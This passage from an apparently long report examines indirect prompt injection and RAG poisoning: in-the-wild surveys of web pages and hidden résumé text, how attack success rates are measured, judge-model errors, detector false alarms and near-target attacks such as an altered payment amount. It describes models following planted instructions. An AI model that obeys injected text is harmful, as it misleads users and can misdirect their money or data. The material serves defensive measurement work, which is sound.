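Google searched the same archive for its report *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on the page, and then had people review the results. The injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions meant to deter AI agents and sometimes guidance meant to make summaries more helpful to readers. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the user's files. It considered the deletion example it examined unlikely to succeed. Most of the people behind these attempts seemed to be experimenting or joking.

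The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It is also hard to tell from one winter's change whether this is a trend or a few sites adding or copying the same text.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have a more obvious motive to inject prompts than most website owners. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). Their detector looked for text invisible to people, such as white letters on a white page, and GPT-5 then judged whether the applicant had meant to manipulate the screening. This process flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

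Over 90% of the résumés with hidden text contained no instruction. Applicants mostly hid lists of skills, false experience or wording from the job advertisement. The published percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or 0.07%, contained hidden instructions. Hidden text without instructions is closer to knowledge poisoning than to indirect prompt injection in the usual sense, and the practice is older than language-model screening. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023 already contained hidden text, presumably to influence keyword-matching software. Hidden keywords can help a candidate-search system find a résumé, whereas an instruction has no effect until a model reads it.

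People who cite the figure can easily miss the distinction. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), for example, describes candidates who hide instructions in their résumés and then gives the rate as roughly one percent.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't quite support this. In a sample of about 62,000 résumés that two detectors examined, the main detector flagged 793, of which an estimated 683 really contained manipulative hidden text. It missed 41 that the other detector found. The false alarms therefore outnumbered the known misses. There could also be many unknown misses. The researchers reviewed 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing, but if 3% of such résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have come up empty about one time in 20:

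(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The true rate could thus be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

The abstract also reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the longer of the two datasets, the share jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 but fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. The estimated number of manipulated résumés in hireEZ's matching product kept growing because more people were applying. Instructions made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the more recent dataset and 4.3% in the longer one, which may mean they are becoming more popular.

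The study can't show whether the hidden text helped any of the real applicants get an interview, because the records didn't include hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems. Barach's benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. With all the filters on, 16.7% of the attacks still worked, but none did once the résumé's text was kept separate from the software's instructions. Barach used artificially generated résumés, however, so neither study measures how hidden text affects outcomes for real applicants.

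### Crude attacks or crude searches

The surveys consistently found that most injections in circulation are simple. Google found little sign that attackers had adopted the data-theft methods researchers published in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found none of the machine-optimised attacks common in academic papers. The present risk therefore seems low. The models in Khodayari and colleagues' test also seldom followed the injections, and Microsoft knows of no exploitation of either Copilot flaw. Attackers may have easier ways to make money.

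But the searches were also much better at finding crude attacks than skilled ones. Both web scans began by looking for stock phrases, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions. This helps explain why 99% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found try to replace the model's task. Many of the successful emails in *LLMail-Inject* read like ordinary business messages, and a search for stock phrases would miss most of them. The résumé detector didn't depend on phrases, so it could have found a skilled attack, but only in hidden text.

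Both web surveys used Common Crawl, so they miss the same content, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different sources. The archive has little from social media and nothing from private mailboxes. It would also miss injections that a page sends only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues mention that the security company Palo Alto Networks reported disguised and changing injections in its own internet data, so at least some people are using more advanced methods.

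The low-risk conclusion is fairly well supported for a strong model that comes across injected text on a public page. It doesn't extend to an attacker who wants a particular company's files, because that attacker has no reason to use a public website when an email or shared document will do, as in EchoLeak and GeminiJack. None of the surveys covers company mailboxes or shared drives, so they can't be used to tell whether skilled attacks there are rare. The absence of known exploitation is also weak evidence of rarity, because EchoLeak would have given the victim little sign of an attack. The companies that run these assistants are in a much better position to find out, since they could examine the emails and documents their products retrieve.

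## How success is counted and how far the numbers reach

Researchers who report an attack success rate (ASR) differ in what they count as a successful attack. Geng and colleagues rely on a judge model's verdict, Yin and colleagues check whether a product appears among three recommendations, and *LLMail-Inject* required a correct tool call. Two tests can therefore both have an ASR of 40% even though the events they count differ greatly in likelihood and harm.

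### One reply, several verdicts

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for the daily meal allowance on business trips. The real policy gives $60, and a planted document gives $90. The assistant replies that the travel policy sets the allowance at $60 a day, although a later notice gives $90.

The simplest rule counts an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, even alongside the true answer. According to *PURPOSE* (2026), a study of knowledge poisoning, earlier work counted a reply only if it contained the planted answer and not the true one. *PURPOSE* itself uses a judge model with a separate label for replies that give both. These replies count towards its broad success rate but not its strict one. They also count as correct answers, so a system's accuracy and its broad success rate can add up to more than 100%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*,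 Dahal and Xiong (2026) have a judge decide whether the reply endorses the planted answer.

| Rule | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|
| Contains the planted answer | Success |
| Contains the planted answer and not the true one | Failure |
| Labels used by De Stefano and colleagues | Ambiguous |
| *PURPOSE*, broad rate | Success |
| *PURPOSE*, strict rate | Failure |
| Endorses the planted answer | Unclear, because the reply doesn't choose |
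| Correct tool call | Depends on the figure the assistant enters in the expense claim |

The best rule for counting success depends on the application. A strict rule may suit a chatbot, because someone who reads this reply can check the two documents. An agent that files the claim has to choose a number, and only the number it chooses matters.

### Errors in string matching

String matching is fast and consistent, but it ignores meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that if the attacker's answer is "no", the reply "I do not know" would count as a successful attack because it contains those letters. The opposite error can occur when the planted answer includes the true one. In an example from *PURPOSE*, the planted answer contains the true answer, "midpiece", so the matching rule classified a successful attack as a failure. Researchers can reduce such errors by matching whole words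 or listing variants of each answer. With variants listed, De Stefano and colleagues' matcher missed a correct answer in about 1% of replies.

Replies that mention a claim without accepting it are harder to score. Dahal and Xiong tested 100 questions from each of two datasets, with one planted passage per question and Llama 3 8B as the generator. They saved the replies with and without each defence and scored each reply twice. One defence, TrustRAG, filters out suspicious passages, then resolves conflicts between the remaining passages and the model's own knowledge. Another, KeywordAgg, gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers' keywords.

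| Dataset | Defence | Replies containing the planted answer | Replies endorsing it, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 60 | 35 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | None | 64 | 42 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

TrustRAG seems useless on HotpotQA and slightly worse than KeywordAgg on Natural Questions when success is counted by string matching, but it is clearly the better defence when success is counted by the judge's verdicts. Dahal and Xiong also read the HotpotQA replies whose string-match label changed when they switched TrustRAG on. Of the 20 apparent new successes for the attacker, 14 only mentioned the planted answer while questioning or rejecting it. String matching therefore penalises a defence that leads the model to mention a false claim and explain why it is doubtful.

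The low endorsement counts don't prove that TrustRAG gives good answers. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted text, the judge couldn't classify 147 of TrustRAG's answers as correct or incorrect. Refusals cause a similar problem because the usual definition of ASR counts them as failed attacks. This is how AttentionTracker reached an ASR of zero on the RAG samples in *PIArena*. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reviews other work on poisoning and finds no paper that reports the share of refusals.

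### Errors by judge models

Judge models handle meaning better, but their reliability varies. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, reports that its judge agreed with human readers on 98% of 200 cases. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found agreement of 91% to 93% across three kinds of attack. Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with people on 64 of the 69 replies where it gave a firm yes or no, but it gave no firm answer on another 26. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that judges often misclassified legitimate one-word answers, such as "yes", as signs of an attack, which inflated the ASR.

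Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. Their examples come from jailbreaking, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, but the formula applies to any judge that answers yes or no:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. The measured ASR is an average over many tests. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close to the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Judge errors therefore matter most for well-defended systems, where nearly all attacks fail.

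A judge can also make different errors on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

Overall agreement with human readers doesn't give the two error rates in the formula. In *PISmith*, the judge disagreed with people on four of 200 cases, each time counting a failed attack as a success. The paper gives 2% as an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but that is four divided by all 200 cases. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes, so if only 50 of the 200 attacks had failed, it would be 8%.

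Judges may be vulnerable to injection too, because the reply they read can repeat the attacker's text. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against one small judge model. Committees of seven different models cut success rates to as low as 10% to 19%.

### Denominators and baselines

The same successes can give very different percentages, depending on what they are divided by. With the dense retriever, Yin and colleagues' instruction override got 35 products recommended. That was 17.5% of all the listings they altered, which measures the attack against the whole pipeline, but 69% of the altered listings that reached the generator, which leaves out failures at retrieval.

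*InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a "bypass rate", which is the share of attacks that still succeed against a defence, out of those that succeeded without one. If 60 of 100 attacks succeed without a defence and 30 of those still succeed with it, the bypass rate is 50%, but the ASR over all 100 may be only 30%. The bypass rate also leaves out attacks that succeed only when the defence is in place. By string matching, TrustRAG stopped 20 of the 60 successes on HotpotQA but introduced 20 new ones. The bypass rate would be 67%, which suggests an improvement, although the total stayed at 60. From their own reading, Dahal and Xiong judged six of the new successes to be real.

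Researchers also need to know how often the attacker's outcome occurs without an attack. Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 HotpotQA replies before they planted anything. Some of these questions may ask the model to choose between two named things, so even a correct reply mentions both. With one planted passage per question, the count rose to 60, but only 46 of those replies had not contained the attacker's answer before. In the default application in *Rag 'n Roll*, the baseline was zero.

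### Sampling error

Even a perfect count comes from a limited number of questions. If they are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n questions is approximately

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In *Rag 'n Roll*, Query+ produced purely false answers to 38.7% of 119 questions, so the margin is

1.96 × √(0.387 × 0.613 / 119) ≈ 0.09

and the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 47%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for a different corpus, model or kind of user.

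The formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. This happened in *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which tested a filter that scores each retrieved page for signs of search manipulation and embedded instructions, then withholds suspicious pages from the model. The test used 300 questions about scientific claims, with planted pages in four styles. With BM25 as the retriever, the filter reduced the share of planted pages among the top ten from 94% to 16%. The study then gave two small models 104 cases in which the planted page was among the top five results, and confirmed no hijacks even without the filter.

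The same calculation as for the sample of 100 résumés gives the highest plausible true rate:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

No attack succeeded in the 104 cases without the filter, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. (Dividing 3 by 104 gives nearly the same answer.) The filter removed the planted page in 83 of those cases, but with no successful attacks to prevent, the experiment couldn't estimate a reduction in attack success, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

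Even the 3% limit could be too low, because the researchers left four cases unresolved for each model and prompt. If all four were successes, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The researchers also settled the final definition of success after seeing preliminary labels, and the two human reviewers they had planned to use were unavailable. The models were also weak, judging only 38% to 52% of the claims correctly with no attack. Some attacks required text in a cipher, and five replies that had first seemed successful didn't contain the correctly transformed text. A small model may fail at such a task because it lacks the ability rather than because it resists the attack.

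Reusing questions makes a sample look larger than it is. The main *SearchInject* test has 1,200 results for each retriever, but each question appears four times, once in each page style. A question that is easy to attack in one style may be easy in the others, so Zhou and colleagues treat the sample as 300 questions and give a cautious range of 63 to 94 percentage points for the 78-point reduction with BM25. In Dahal and Xiong's tests, groups of ten questions share planted passages, so 100 questions provide less information than 100 independent ones would.

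### Success per attempt and within several attempts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Researchers can report the average over repeated runs, which estimates success per attempt, or count a case as a success if any of k attempts works. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the Opus 4.5 example.

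Confusing the two measures can make one attack look far better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request, while another scored 31% with only one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The number of attempts also affects how to read Dziemian's (2026) statement about the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena that "No model was immune." Contestants made an average of about 21,000 attempts per model. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independent of the others, they would have had an 88% chance of breaking a model at least once.

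Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose an attack works 40% of the time on half of the questions and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 20% per attempt. From that average, the formula predicts success within three attempts on 49% of questions, but the real figure is 39%. Gong and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They tried three different instructions on each sample, and one set succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on 15.9% of single attempts and on 33.0% of samples within three attempts, compared with the 40.5% that the formula predicts.

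CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, suggests that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate in CAISI's tests from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, just two would have given 82%, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular cases.

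In a RAG system, the attacker may get more attempts without doing anything, because every employee who asks about the subject of a planted document creates another one. But these attempts all use the same text, so they are probably less independent than a series of rewritten emails.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Yin and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise the seven attacks they had run on their shopping assistant. They report its performance as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks found):

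F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When half of the listings contained an attack, the average F1 was 96.9%. When about one in ten did, it fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the alarms were false.

Yin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the mix of listings, since a test with nine clean listings for every attacked one offers more chances for a false alarm. The mix explains most of the increase. The balanced test's results imply that the detector caught about 97% of attacked listings and flagged about 2.8% of clean ones. If exactly one in ten listings were attacked, those rates would make about 21% of the alarms false. The rest of the increase could be because fewer than one in ten listings were attacked, or because the detector made more mistakes on the clean ones.

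Attacks are far rarer in most real corpora. Suppose a company runs the same detector over 100,000 documents, of which ten contain attacks. It would probably find all ten, or miss one. It would also flag 2.8% of the 99,990 clean documents, which is about 2,800 false alarms:

10 / (10 + 2,800) ≈ 0.4%

Only about one alarm in 280 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean document in 10,000. The *SearchInject* filter withheld about 0.6% of clean pages, which would still mean 600 false alarms here. That might be acceptable if the system only skips a page and uses the next one, but not if a person has to investigate each alarm.

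Detectors can also fail when the attack changes. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores, set to flag about 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, each stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. This may be because planted text no longer stands out when it fills most of the results.

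### Goals that nobody tested

A test covers only the outcomes that its designers thought of. Gong and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a public announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. The attacker asks for the same announcement, but with an 11 a.m. start or with the organiser's private phone number added. Gong and colleagues call this near-target prompt injection. In many older benchmarks, the attacker makes an unrelated request instead.

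The comparison used three sets of requests on ten *PIArena* datasets. The fixed set contains the original *PIArena* requests. Requests in the second set ask for errors close to the right answer, and those in the third ask for harmful content related to the task. An attack counted as a success only if the outcome didn't also occur without it. The table shows the share of samples on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

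| Model | Original requests | Nearby errors | Nearby harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have seemed almost immune in a test that used only the original requests. The ranking also depends on the goal, since Gemini 3.7 Flash was best at resisting nearby errors and Claude Opus 5 at resisting nearby harmful content.

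The higher rates don't necessarily mean greater danger. Many of the nearby errors are small, such as naming only one of two hormones, and a phishing link could do more damage. Three experts confirmed 91% of a sample of the error requests for these tasks, so some weren't errors. Gong and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning turned off or set low where they could choose, and more reasoning might have helped. But small changes can matter a lot when an agent handles money. In one of their banking tasks, the attacker raises a recurring payment from 50 to 51 and leaves the recipient unchanged.

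The gaps that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues found in nine benchmarks mostly involve rarer properties, such as an instruction that changes the agent's memory or one split across several documents. Of the 19 pairs of properties left untested, 15 combine two rarer ones, although only 36 of the 144 possible pairs do. The number of samples is a poor measure of this kind of coverage. *LLMail-Inject*, for example, has over 200,000 attack texts but only four scenarios.

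In one experiment with 40 AgentDojo cases, GPT-5.6 Luna resisted every original attack, but seven (17.5%) succeeded after the researchers rewrote the injected instructions. The new instructions were conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or reply. With 40 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 32%, and the researchers had chosen the model partly because of its perfect score on the originals. The test still shows that a perfect score on those 40 cases didn't extend to close variants, but it is too small to rank the defences. With the MELON defence, 20% of attacks succeeded, which is one more success than with no defence.

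### How results go out of date

A success rate applies to the versions of the model and product that were tested, and it can become obsolete within months. In *PIArena*, GPT-5 followed a bare injected request in 70% of the SQuAD v2 samples, and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did so in 31%. When Gong and colleagues used *PIArena*'s requests for the same dataset, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Better models probably account for much of the fall, but the tests also differed. Gong and colleagues told the models that the documents were untrusted, and picked requests at random instead of using the one written for each document.

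Low rates go out of date as well, as attackers move on to new methods, so CAISI advises evaluators to keep adapting their tests.

A RAG product can change while its language model stays the same. The provider might replace the embedding model, shorten the chunks or add a reranker, and employees add and delete documents every day. Any of these changes can affect whether a planted text reaches the language model. A useful report therefore gives the date of the test and the version of every component. Researchers who save every reply, as Dahal and Xiong did, can rescore old results under a new definition of success, but they need a new test to see how an updated system behaves.
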